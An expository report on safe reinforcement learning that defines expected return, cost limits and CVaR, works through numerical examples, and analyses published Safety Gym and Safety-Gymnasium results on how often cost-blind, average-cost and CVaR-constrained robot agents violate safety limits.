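# Constraint violations by risk-neutral agents in safe reinforcement-learning benchmarks

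## Expected return, safety costs and worst-case measures

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a simulated maze, a robot's body or a road with other cars. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the agent to collect more of it. In some tasks, some of the behavior that earns reward also does damage. Safe reinforcement learning deals with these tasks. Its benchmarks are simulations whose designers have marked certain events as unsafe, such as breaking a fragile object or entering a hazardous area.

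In many of these benchmarks, agents trained only to maximize their average score often act unsafely, and they do so more than agents trained with a limit on unsafe events or with extra weight on their worst outcomes. This may be small-scale evidence for the broader worry that optimizing a score pushes a system toward rare, severe losses that do not show up in the score, but that depends on why the agents acted unsafely. Stating that question precisely requires a few definitions.

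### Policy, episode and return

A policy is the rule an agent follows: for each situation, it gives a probability to every available action. An episode is one run of the task, for instance one attempt at the maze, and it unfolds in discrete time steps. The return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects in one episode,

$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t ,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the last step. (Many papers shrink later rewards by a discount factor just below 1. Nothing in what follows turns on it.)

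The environment is random, and often the policy is too, so the return varies from episode to episode. The expected return, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]$, is the mean return over all the episodes a policy $\pi$ could produce, weighted by their probabilities. In a complex task, this mean can't be calculated directly. A typical training algorithm runs a batch of episodes, makes the actions that led to high returns more likely, and repeats. Because the batches are random, two training runs on the same task can produce different policies. Researchers therefore repeat the training several times and call each independent run a seed, after the number used to initialize its random number generator.

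A risk-neutral agent is trained to maximize expected return, with no extra weight on bad outcomes. A certain return of 10 therefore counts the same as an even chance of 0 or 20. Godbout and Durand (2025) point out in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that the policy with the highest expected return can still produce catastrophic episodes.

### Costs and cost limits

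Many safety benchmarks return a cost, $c_t$, in addition to the reward. The cost records unsafe events, and the agent may or may not train on it. A violation is a time step on which the agent does something the benchmark marks as unsafe. In the simplest scheme, the cost is 1 on each of these steps and 0 on all others, so an episode's total cost is its number of violations.

The usual framework for combining the two signals is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of a task: states, actions, rewards, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds costs and a limit on them. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed it as the field's main formalism and used this form:

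$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d .$$

The designer chooses the cost limit $d$. An agent trained on this problem is an average-cost agent. A cost-blind agent, by contrast, is a risk-neutral agent whose reward contains no information about the cost. The unconstrained agents in Safety Gym, the benchmark suite from the same paper, are cost-blind.

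Ray and colleagues give two reasons against subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe event. First, nobody can tell before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. The agent learns unsafe behavior if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. Second, a fixed penalty that eventually yields a safe policy does not enforce safety during training. They also object to worst-case measures on the return, because a single reward then has to express both how well the agent does the task and how safely.

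The limit in the formula applies only to the average cost, so it can admit policies that rarely fail but fail badly when they do. Suppose one policy commits exactly one violation in every episode, while another commits none in 99 episodes out of 100 and a hundred in the remaining one. Both have an expected cost of 1, so a cost limit of 1 admits both. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call the standard constrained objective "inherently risk-neutral" for this reason. *SteinGate* (2026), a paper on constraints that respond to the tail of the cost distribution, also criticizes the objective for letting a policy offset rare catastrophic failures with many safe runs and stay within its limit. An average-cost agent takes cost into account, unlike a cost-blind agent, but it is no more averse to a rare disaster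 than its limit on the mean requires.

### CVaR, the mean of the worst outcomes

The measure that most risk-averse methods in these benchmarks use comes from finance. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. For returns, where low is bad,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q_\beta(R)\, d\beta ,$$

where $q_\beta(R)$ is the $\beta$-quantile, the return that separates the worst fraction $\beta$ of episodes from the rest. In plain terms: sort the episodes from worst to best, keep the bottom fraction $\alpha$, and average them. At $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary mean, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 it approaches the worst outcome that can occur. For costs, where high is bad, the average runs over the top fraction instead. The two policies with an expected cost of 1 come apart at once on this measure. At $\alpha = 0.05$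 over costs, the steady policy has a CVaR of 1 and the erratic one a CVaR of 20, since a fifth of its worst 5% of episodes cost 100 and the others nothing.

Banks had long relied on the quantile alone, which they called value at risk. Acerbi and Tasche (2001) objected in *Expected Shortfall* (their name for CVaR) that the quantile does not reflect how large the losses beyond it are. CVaR does, because it averages those losses.

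Godbout and Durand give an equivalent definition of CVaR as the lowest mean return an adversary can produce by multiplying the probability of any outcome by up to $1/\alpha$, provided that the probabilities still add up to 1. At $\alpha = 0.05$, a risk-averse agent therefore values a policy as a risk-neutral agent would if bad outcomes were up to twenty times more likely.

Papers use $\alpha$ in two opposite senses. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) uses an $\alpha$ near 1 for risk neutrality and an $\alpha$ near 0 for strong risk aversion. In *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) treat $\alpha$ as a confidence level such as 0.95 or 0.99 and average over the worst $1-\alpha$ of outcomes, so a value near 1 means extreme caution. McCarthy and colleagues use both conventions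 within one paper. Below, $\alpha$ is always the worst fraction of outcomes, so 0.05 means the worst 5%.

### A worked example

Let an episode consist of a single choice between two actions. Action A always pays 10. Action B pays 12 with probability 0.99 and otherwise loses 100. The mean of B is

$$0.99 \times 12 - 0.01 \times 100 = 10.88 .$$

Its worst 5% consists of the 1% of episodes in which it loses 100 and another 4% in which it pays 12, so over returns

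$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05}(B) = \frac{0.01 \times (-100) + 0.04 \times 12}{0.05} = -10.4 .$$

The adversary gets the same figure by raising the chance of the loss from 1% to 20%. For action A, the mean and the CVaR are both 10.

A risk-neutral agent chooses B, which is correct by its own standard because B earns 0.88 more per episode on average, losses included. An agent that maximizes CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ chooses A, and it would do the same at much larger values of $\alpha$. For any $\alpha$ from 0.01 up, the CVaR of B is $12 - 1.12/\alpha$, which exceeds 10 only when $\alpha$ is above 0.56, so even an agent that considers the worse half of its outcomes rejects B. The convention for $\alpha$ matters a great deal, however. A reader who mistook a confidence level of 0.95 for a worst fraction would compute 10.82 instead of −10.4 and find no reason to reject B.

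*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) defines CVaR as the mean of all returns at or below the $\alpha$-quantile. This is correct when returns vary continuously, but it fails for action B. The 5% quantile is 12 and every outcome is at or below 12, so the formula gives the plain mean of 10.88. The integral above avoids this by counting only as much of the probability at 12 as is needed to fill the 5%, which Rockafellar and Uryasev describe as splitting the atom.

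If the loss rises from 100 to 300, the mean of B falls to 8.88 and its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ falls to −50.4. B is then worse than A both on average and in the tail, so a risk-neutral agent should refuse it, just as a risk-averse one should. A and B have equal means when the loss is 188.

But the agent has to learn this from experience. Suppose it has tried B in 100 episodes. The chance that none of them contains the loss is $0.99^{100}$, about 37%, and B's sample average is then 12. In another 37% of such samples there is exactly one loss, which gives the true average of 8.88. In the remaining 26% there are two or more losses, and B looks worse than it is. An agent that relies on its sample average therefore chooses B in more than a third of cases, even though B is the wrong choice under its objective. The opposite error is also possible. With the original loss of 100, two losses in the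 sample lower the average to 9.76, and the agent rejects B even though B has the higher expected return.

A risk-averse objective does not protect against a loss that never appears in the sample. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes the standard way to train on CVaR, which is to run a batch of $N$ episodes and update the policy from the $\alpha N$ with the worst returns. With 100 episodes and $\alpha = 0.05$, those are the worst five. If the loss does not occur in any of the 100, all five return 12, the estimated CVaR is 12, and the risk-averse agent picks B, as the other agents do. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) addresses the shortage of extreme observations by fitting a curve to the moderately bad outcomes and extrapolating from it. This can work where moderate losses give some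 indication of extreme ones, but action B has no moderate losses to fit.

### Three reasons for a violation

Suppose a benchmark counts each choice of B as a violation, and an agent keeps choosing B. In this example, there could be three quite different reasons for that behavior, and the violation count would be the same for each.

An agent's training may leave out the cost entirely. Suppose B always gives a reward of 12, and the environment records its rare bad outcome only as a separate cost of 100. An agent trained only on reward will choose B over an alternative that gives 10, however large the cost is. This does not show recklessness or a preference for risk, because the reward carries no risk. If training does include the cost, whether the agent can choose B depends on the form of the limit. The expected cost of B is 1 per episode, so a limit of 5 on the average cost allows it. A limit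 of 5 on the CVaR of costs at $\alpha = 0.05$ rules out always choosing B, because that CVaR is 20. Even if the bad outcome had a cost of 1,000, an agent with a limit of 5 on the average cost could still choose B in half of its episodes.

The agent may also have accepted a worthwhile gamble. This is the original case, in which the loss of 100 is part of the return, the agent has a fair estimate of how often it happens, and B is still better on average. More training will not change the choice, because it follows correctly from the objective. If the designers dislike the result, they disagree with the objective or with the size of the penalty they chose. An environment that subtracts 100 for an event that does 300 worth of damage will produce agents that accept the event, which is correct under the reward they were given.

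Finally, the agent may have misjudged the gamble because it had limited data. In this case, the loss of 300 counts in full and B is worse on average, but the agent chooses B because its sample contained no loss. More data, or data collected where losses are likely, would correct this without changing the objective.

To tell the cases apart, one has to look past the violation count. Whether the cost enters the reward is a matter of reading the benchmark's reward function. If it does, the next thing to establish is the true expected return of the risky behavior and of the safe alternative, either from the environment's known probabilities or from far more episodes than the agent trained on. Where the risky behavior has the higher true mean, the agent accepted a gamble that its objective favors. Where it has the lower one, the agent made a mistake, and too few losses in the sample is one possible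 cause; an algorithm that gets stuck on a poor policy is another. (Violations early in training need no such diagnosis. An agent that learns by trial and error will try harmful things before it has learned much of anything.)

### Drift

The broader worry about optimizers is that a policy's tail exposure, the amount it stands to lose in its rare worst outcomes, rises as training or selection proceeds, while its measured score improves or holds. This report calls that rise drift.

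The version of the example with a loss of 300 shows what pure drift would look like. Suppose training gradually raises the probability of choosing B from 0 to 1, and the loss happens not to occur in any of the episodes used to compute the score.

| Probability of choosing B | Average return with no loss in the sample | True expected return | True CVaR of returns, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.00 | 10.0 |
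| 0.1 | 10.2 | 9.89 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 11.0 | 9.44 | −21.0 |
| 1 | 12.0 | 8.88 | −50.4 |

The score rises at every stage while the policy gets slightly worse on average and much worse in the tail. With a loss of 100, the CVaR would also fall, from 10 to −10.4, but the true mean would rise from 10 to 10.88. That would still count as drift, because the definition applies whenever the tail gets worse while the score looks good, whether the agent is making a mistake or a trade that its objective rewards.

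Selecting among policies can favor B just as training can. Suppose a developer tests ten candidate policies that all choose B, which risks a loss of 300, and scores each on its own 100 episodes. The chance that at least one policy never incurs the loss and averages 12 is about 99%. If the developer keeps the top scorer, that policy will be chosen over one that always chooses A.

To show drift, a study would need to measure tail exposure and score together at several points in training, with the same $\alpha$ and over several seeds. Two points are probably too few, because an untrained policy can have a terrible tail through incompetence. Tail exposure may then fall at first and rise only once the agent is good enough to find risks that raise its score. Comparing a trained risk-neutral agent with a trained risk-averse one gives even weaker evidence. It can show that the two objectives lead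 to policies with different tails, but not that either agent's tail exposure grew as its score rose.

Learning curves that track only averages cannot show whether violations are concentrated in a few episodes. Ray and colleagues, for example, track the average return, the average cost per episode, and the average cost per step over the whole run. An average cost per episode that stays at 1 throughout training could mean one violation in every episode, or a shift toward a hundred violations in one episode out of a hundred. Measuring the tail also takes many more episodes than measuring the score. A test of action B on 100 new episodes would have a 37% chance of yielding a CVaR of 12 and showing no tail exposure.

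## Safety Gym: agents that are never told about the cost

The unconstrained agents in Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, had no information about the cost. They committed far more violations than agents with a cost limit, and the same gap appears in Safety-Gymnasium, the suite's successor.

### Robots, tasks and clutter

In each Safety Gym environment, a simulated robot moves around a flat, cluttered area. Ray and colleagues provide three robots: Point, which turns and drives forward or backward; Car, which has two independently driven wheels; and Doggo, which walks on four legs. The three tasks are Goal, in which the robot must reach a marked spot; Button, in which it must press the highlighted button; and Push, in which it must push a box to a marked spot. Whenever the robot succeeds, the environment sets a new target and leaves everything else in place, so the agent can score many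 times in one episode. The agent also earns a small reward for progress toward the current target.

The clutter consists of hazards (circles on the ground that the robot should not enter), fragile vases, rigid pillars, moving objects called gremlins, and buttons other than the highlighted one. Each pairing of robot and task has a level 1 version with some clutter and a level 2 version with much more, for 18 environments in total. The layout changes at random at the start of every episode, so an agent can't memorize a safe route and has to react to its sensors, which include a simulated lidar that can detect each kind of object separately.

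At every step the environment returns a reward and, separately, a cost, which is 1 if the step is unsafe and 0 otherwise. Episodes last 1,000 steps, so an episode's cost can't exceed 1,000. The cost limit in the experiments is 25, or 2.5% of steps. All violations count equally, so clipping the edge of a hazard for one step adds the same cost as hitting a vase. By this measure no single event is severe, and an episode's cost is large only if many of its steps are unsafe.

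Ray and colleagues trained Point and Car agents for 10 million steps (10,000 episodes) and Doggo agents for 100 million steps, with three seeds per environment. Two of their algorithms, PPO and TRPO, are standard methods that keep each policy update small, and here they trained on the task reward alone. These runs were a check on the benchmark, since the environments would have been useless for comparing safety methods if agents that ignored the cost were safe anyway. They show that doing the task well does not automatically make behavior safe, but they were not meant to show how an agent treats a danger it knows about.

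Consider a hazard that lies between the robot and its goal. The hazard has no physical effect, so driving through it loses no reward, while driving around it uses up steps that could go toward the next goal. A cost-blind agent should drive through. So should an agent trained on the CVaR of returns, at any α, because crossing the hazard leaves the return in the worst episodes unchanged too. (Pillars are a partial exception. They are solid, so hitting one can slow the robot down and lower its return a little.)

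### Fixed fines and adjustable fines

OpenAI's 2019 post announcing *Safety Gym* gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the developer fixes the fine in advance and trips pay well enough, reckless driving can be more profitable than careful driving. Suppose a trip pays 20, a careful car completes 10 trips a day without a collision, and a reckless car completes 12 but averages half a collision a day. The reckless car then earns more whenever the fine is below 80.

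That car factors in collisions and accepts them for the money, which makes it a case of an accepted gamble. The cost-blind agents in Safety Gym, by contrast, are fined nothing for violations. In the videos that accompany the post, a red light flashes around the robot at each violation, but the task reward does not change. These agents would behave the same way whether a violation stood for a scratch or a death, so their behavior doesn't show what fine they would accept.

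OpenAI's alternative is to choose an acceptable collision rate and adjust the fine until the car meets it. Lagrangian methods do this automatically. They replace the constrained problem with

$$\max_\theta \; \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \Big[ J_r(\theta) - \lambda \,\big(J_c(\theta) - d\big) \Big] ,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $J_r$ is its expected return, $J_c$ its expected cost and $d$ the cost limit. The multiplier $\lambda$ is the fine per violation. Training alternates between two updates. The policy improves its return minus the current fines, and then the multiplier moves according to

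$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\big)$$

with a small step size $\eta$. With $\eta = 0.01$ and a limit of 25, an average cost of 55 raises the fine by 0.30, and an average cost of 20 lowers it by 0.05. The fine keeps rising for as long as the average cost is above the limit, however well violations pay. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, which add this fine to PPO and TRPO, are average-cost agents. The multiplier responds only to the mean cost, not to its tail.

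The policy takes time to respond to a new penalty, so costs tend to swing above and below the limit. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, found that PPO-Lagrangian spent more of its training far above or far below the limit than CPO, which recalculates its penalty at every update. They also found that Lagrangian methods were sensitive to their settings. A high initial penalty makes exploration safer but can interfere with the task, while a low one delays the discovery of safe policies. Their experiments started the penalty at 0.001, so the constrained agents began training with almost no incentive to avoid costs.

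A fixed penalty is hard to set well. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) tested a method in which each violation reduces the weight of the current reward and all later rewards by an amount the developer sets. On the PointGoal task, agents with the weakest setting reached a return of 26.9 and a cost of 45.7, about the same as agents that are never told about the cost. These agents were told about the cost, but the penalty was too weak to change their behavior much. A penalty ten times as strong brought the cost down to 22.9, just under the limit, but the return fell to −0.3. At a hundred times the original strength, the return was still about zero and the cost rose to 69.4. Those agents neither did the task nor avoided the hazards, so a high violation count can also come from incompetence.

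### Results over 18 environments

Returns and costs differ a lot between environments, so Ray and colleagues divide each result by PPO's before averaging. PPO therefore scores 1 on every measure. They define constraint violation as the amount by which an agent's average cost exceeds the limit of 25, divided by PPO's excess. An agent below the limit scores 0. If PPO averaged a cost of 75 in some environment, for example, an agent that averaged 50 would score 0.5.

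| Algorithm | Uses the cost | Return | Excess over the cost limit | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | no | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | no | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | yes | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | yes | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | yes | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

PPO-Lagrangian almost eliminated the excess cost, but its return was about three quarters lower than PPO's. CPO kept most of the return, but its cost stayed well above the limit, which Ray and colleagues attribute to approximation errors in its updates. The last column covers all of training, including the early stages, when constrained agents were still learning what to avoid. These algorithms can learn about unsafe events only by causing them, so even the agents that ended up near the limit committed many violations during training.

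Ray and colleagues conclude that cost and reward trade off against each other. This seems right overall, but part of the apparent trade-off comes from constrained agents that failed at the task. On the six Doggo environments, PPO learned to walk the robot to its targets, but PPO-Lagrangian did not, and its normalized return was 0.0. A robot that stays in place can easily keep under a cost limit. The simpler Point robot gives a fairer comparison, and there TRPO-Lagrangian kept 0.565 of PPO's return with an excess of only 0.014.

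The Point results also suggest that much of PPO's cost did not increase its return. CPO matched PPO's return on these environments (1.005) with about a third of its excess cost (0.353). TRPO, which also ignores cost during training, earned 44% more return than PPO at a slightly lower cost. Nothing in PPO's training discouraged violations, so it probably committed them even where they didn't save time.

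### Violations on 6% to 96% of steps

Safety-Gymnasium, the successor that Ji and colleagues built, keeps the Safety Gym tasks and adds others, including a family in which simulated animals and humanoids earn reward for running fast. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, the results page of a software library by many of the same researchers, gives unnormalized returns and costs after 10 million training steps, again with a cost limit of 25. In three of its tasks, PPO and PPO-Lagrangian compare as follows. (PointGoal1 is the Goal task at level 1 with the Point robot, and AntVelocity rewards a four-legged robot for speed.)

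| Task | PPO return | PPO cost | PPO-Lagrangian return | PPO-Lagrangian cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 55.7 | 13.0 | 25.8 |
| CarButton1 | 17.5 | 374.0 | 0.3 | 55.5 |
| AntVelocity | 5,978 | 958.1 | 3,262 | 12.1 |

If each unit of cost is one step out of 1,000, PPO committed violations on about 6% of steps in PointGoal1, 37% in CarButton1 and 96% in AntVelocity. On average, violations were common and each one was small. A shortage of data can't explain them, because at PointGoal1's 55.7 violations per episode, a training batch of 20,000 steps contains about 1,100. PPO did not use the cost, but an algorithm that did would have had plenty to learn from.

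On PointGoal1, cost-blind agents with similar returns also had very different costs. OmniSafe's four cost-blind algorithms all reached returns between 25 and 27, but their costs were 46 for TRPO, 56 for PPO, 58 for natural policy gradient, and 201 for plain policy gradient.

Sometimes the safer agent also gets a higher return. In Ji and colleagues' results, PPO had a return of 11.3 and a cost of 106 on RacecarGoal1, a Goal task with a more realistic car, while TRPO-Lagrangian had a return of 13.4 and a cost of 19. On CarPush1, PPO had a return of 1.13 and a cost of 181, while TRPO-Lagrangian had a return of 1.48 and a cost of 18. The underlying algorithms differ, so the constraint may not explain the higher returns. But PPO clearly hadn't found the best policy even on return alone, and a high return in these two tasks didn't require so many violations.

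In CarButton1, PPO-Lagrangian cut the cost from 374 to 55.5, still more than twice the limit, and its return fell almost to zero. The penalty largely stopped the car from doing the task but did not make it safe. Much of the difference in violations therefore comes from the agent rarely pressing the right button.

How closely the average-cost agents keep to the limit also depends on who trains them. Ji and colleagues' PPO agents had costs of 48, 399 and 944 on the three tasks in the table, close to OmniSafe's. Their PPO-Lagrangian agents had costs of 38, 12 and 5, missing the limit on PointGoal1 but meeting it on CarButton1. OmniSafe's figures also have large spreads, such as 25.8 ± 35.0 for PPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal1 and 55.5 ± 89.6 on CarButton1. Costs can't be negative, so if these are standard deviations, some evaluations must have had costs far above the average. Limits on worst-case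 cost are meant to prevent such high costs.

### Half of PPO's top speed

The figure of 958 for AntVelocity looks the most alarming, in large part because of how the designers defined the cost. The cost is 1 on each step above a speed limit and 0 otherwise, according to both the appendix of Ji and colleagues' paper and Safety-Gymnasium's documentation, although another passage in the paper describes it as the speed itself. According to the documentation's *Safe Velocity* page, the designers set the limit by training PPO until it converged, recording the highest speed each robot reached, and halving it.

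This setup therefore almost guarantees that an unconstrained PPO agent trained to convergence will break the limit. The agent earns reward for speed, has no information about the limit, and can be expected to run faster than it, since the limit is half the speed PPO is known to reach. Exceeding the limit also does the robot no harm, such as making it fall more often or wear out. The violation count of 958 shows that the agent runs fast for nearly the whole episode, which is the behavior it is rewarded for.

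The same definition probably explains much of the reward that constrained agents lose in these tasks. Ji and colleagues report that PPO-Lagrangian reduced cost by 98% across the velocity tasks and gave up 45% of the reward. If reward grows roughly in proportion to speed, a robot that must stay below half its top speed should lose about half its reward. The comparison shows that a Lagrangian penalty can enforce a speed limit very effectively. But it is weak evidence about how reward maximization affects safety, because the designers set the limit at a speed they knew a reward-maximizing agent would exceed.

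### Cost as training proceeds

Ray and colleagues plot every algorithm's average return and average cost throughout training, and these learning curves are the suite's only direct evidence of change over time. Their written conclusions instead compare algorithms and difficulty levels. Agents that are never told about the cost reach high returns by acting unsafely, and their costs rise sharply from level 1 to level 2, while constrained agents settle at lower returns and costs. Ray and colleagues do not conclude that a single agent's cost rises as its return does.

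Combining two studies of the newer suite allows a rough check. Milosevic and colleagues trained PPO for 1 million steps, and OmniSafe trained it for 10 million.

| Task | Return at 1 million steps | Cost at 1 million | Return at 10 million | Cost at 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 44.6 | 1.4 | 5,978 | 958 |
| HumanoidVelocity | 506 | 1.3 | 9,116 | 960 |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 1,671 | 151 | 6,922 | 919 |
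| HopperVelocity | 491 | 135 | 2,337 | 550 |
| PointGoal1 | 25.2 | 50.6 | 25.4 | 55.7 |
| CarButton1 | 16.8 | 333 | 17.5 | 374 |

The two studies use different code, seeds and averaging methods, and together they give only two points per task, so the results don't form a learning curve. Still, the differences in the velocity tasks are too large for this to matter much. After 1 million steps the ant had barely learned to move, so it could hardly exceed the speed limit. By 10 million steps it ran above the limit almost all the time. Cost necessarily rose with competence in these tasks, because the reward is for speed and the cost is for speed above a threshold.

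In the two navigation tasks, by contrast, PPO had already reached its final return by 1 million steps, and another 9 million steps raised the average cost only slightly, by less than the spread in OmniSafe's results. There is therefore no sign that further optimization made these agents much less safe once their return had leveled off. The cost may have risen earlier, while they were still learning to reach their targets, but a comparison that starts at 1 million steps would not show it.

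In some navigation tasks, however, cost rises with training. In RacecarCircle1, a car earns reward for driving along a circle, part of which lies outside the permitted area. Milosevic and colleagues' PPO agents had a return of 35 and a cost of 194 after 1 million steps, and Ji and colleagues' agents had a return of 82 and a cost of 397 after 10 million. As in the velocity tasks, the designers put the unsafe region where agents can earn more reward, so a better-performing agent spends more time in it unless training discourages this.

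All of these figures are averages over episodes, so they leave open whether tail exposure changed.

### Violations within and across episodes

Milosevic and colleagues come closer to the distribution behind the averages with what they call a violation-depth profile. Let $G_t$ be the cost that an agent has accumulated in an episode by step $t$. The profile is

$$\Omega_\pi(b) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \, \mathbf{1}\{G_t \ge b\}\Big] ,$$

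where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma = 0.99$ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight. In words, it is the weighted number of steps that the agent spends with an accumulated cost of at least $b$. Dividing by 100, the total weight of all steps, gives a probability: stop the episode at a random moment, with earlier moments more likely, and this is the chance that the agent has already accumulated a cost of $b$ or more. A profile that starts high and falls slowly belongs to an agent that violates in most episodes and keeps doing so. One that starts low and falls slowly belongs to an agent that usually stays clean but, once it begins to violate, runs up a large total.

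To predict where their own method would work, they computed profiles for unconstrained agents trained to convergence with soft actor-critic (SAC), another standard algorithm. Exponential curves closely fit the profiles for the ant and half-cheetah velocity tasks. At $b$ near zero, the curves start at 77 for the ant and 81 for the half-cheetah, out of a possible 100, so at a randomly chosen moment these agents have usually exceeded the speed limit already. The half-cheetah's average discounted cost is 80, also out of 100, so it is above the limit for most of the early part of the episode.

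For PointGoal, the fitted curve starts at only 3.8, and the agents committed violations in just 13% of episodes. The share was 11% for PointPush and 18% for the humanoid velocity task. Milosevic and colleagues treat the profile test as inconclusive in these three tasks because so few episodes contained violations. The average discounted cost in PointGoal was 4.2, so the 13% of episodes with violations must have averaged about 32 out of 100. The agents avoided the hazards in most episodes, but in the rest they spent roughly a third of the weighted steps inside them. One possible cause is the random layout, which may sometimes put hazards where a direct route has to cross them.

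The 6% figure for PPO on PointGoal1 is an average, so it could describe an agent that clips a few hazards in every episode or one whose violations are bunched like SAC's. If they were bunched that way, PPO's average cost of 50.6 at 1 million steps would come from about one episode in eight, each with a cost of around 390. The published results for PPO give only means and spreads, so it is unclear which description is closer to the truth. Even in the bunched case, bad episodes would be fairly common, and each would consist of several hundred mild events that the agent could have detected but had no reason to avoid.

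## Safety Gym with limits on average or worst-case cost

Unlike agents that ignore cost, agents with a limit on average cost have an incentive to avoid violations, but not to spread them evenly across episodes. Several groups have compared these agents on Safety Gym tasks with risk-averse agents, which must keep the CVaR of costs under the limit. The risk-averse agents' worst episodes usually have lower costs, partly because the same limit is much stricter when it applies to the CVaR instead of the average. All CVaR figures below are for costs, so higher is worse.

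### What a limit on the average allows

*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) gives a two-step example. At each step the agent either moves, which gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stays put, which gives neither. The cost limit is 1.95 per episode. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has an expected cost of 1.8, which is within the limit, but in 81% of episodes it moves twice and exceeds the limit with a cost of 2.

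The excess is tiny in this case. When a few episodes are far above the limit instead, it can be much larger, and Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, prove how far that can go. If costs can't be negative, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{\alpha} ,$$

and the two sides are equal when all of the cost falls in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. An agent with a limit of 25 on its average cost can therefore have a CVaR of 250 at α = 0.1.

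Safety Gym also limits the tail of the cost distribution, because an episode's cost cannot exceed 1,000, which is 40 times the usual limit of 25. An agent that averages 25 can therefore reach the ceiling in at most one episode out of 40. Some Safety-Gymnasium tasks have a somewhat higher ceiling because they add up several kinds of violation within one step. Whatever the agent trains on, these tasks cannot produce a loss so large that it matters even at one episode in a million.

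### A cost critic with a mean and a variance

Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), the method that Yang and colleagues propose, builds on SAC-Lagrangian, which adds an adjustable fine for violations to SAC. Both methods use a cost critic, a neural network that estimates the future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$. SAC-Lagrangian's critic estimates only the mean of that cost, $Q$. WCSAC adds a second network for its variance, $V$. If $c$ is the immediate cost, $\gamma$ the discount factor and a prime marks the next step, the two networks learn to satisfy

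$$Q = c + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q'] , \qquad V = c^2 + 2\gamma c\,\mathbb{E}[Q'] + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[V' + Q'^2\big] - Q^2 .$$

The second equation is the ordinary definition of variance, the mean of the square minus the square of the mean, with the square of "cost now plus discounted cost later" multiplied out. WCSAC then treats the future cost as Gaussian, which gives its CVaR directly:

$$\Gamma_\alpha = Q + \frac{\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\big)}{\alpha}\,\sqrt{V} ,$$

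where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

With α = 0.1, the factor in front of the standard deviation is 0.1755/0.1 = 1.755. A policy with a mean cost of 20 and a standard deviation of 30 therefore has a CVaR of 20 + 1.755 × 30, or about 73. If the limit is 25, this policy satisfies a constraint on average cost, but its CVaR is almost three times the limit under WCSAC. Even with a mean of zero, the formula would give about 53, so the agent also has to reduce the variation in its costs.

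The policy maximizes expected return plus SAC's bonus for randomness, minus $\kappa\,\Gamma_\alpha$. Training adjusts the penalty weight $\kappa$ according to $\Gamma_\alpha$ instead of the mean cost. At α = 1 the variance term vanishes and WCSAC becomes SAC-Lagrangian, so comparing the two isolates the effect of replacing a mean limit with a CVaR limit.

The weak point is the Gaussian assumption, which can make the formula's CVaR too low or too high. A Gaussian with mean 20 and standard deviation 30 puts a quarter of its probability on negative costs, which are impossible. At α = 0.1, the formula gives a CVaR of 73 for any distribution with that mean and standard deviation. If nine episodes in ten cost 10 and the tenth costs 110, the mean and standard deviation are still 20 and 30, but the CVaR is 110. If four episodes in 13 cost 65 and the rest cost nothing, the mean and standard deviation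 are again the same, but the CVaR is 65.

### One hazard and a very uneven agent

Yang and colleagues tested WCSAC mainly in StaticEnv, a simplified Safety Gym task with one fixed hazard, one fixed goal and a random starting position. The agent loses 0.2 of reward at every step, which encourages it to reach the goal quickly. The cost limit was 15. They trained each agent with three seeds and ran 100 test episodes per seed.

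| Agent | Return | Mean cost | CVaR, α = 0.5 | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC (cost-blind) | 0.97 | 21.7 | 42.8 | 56.5 |
| SAC-Lagrangian (average-cost) | 0.27 | 14.3 | 28.6 | 141.8 |
| WCSAC, trained at α = 0.9 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 31.4 |
| WCSAC, trained at α = 0.5 | 0.19 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 |
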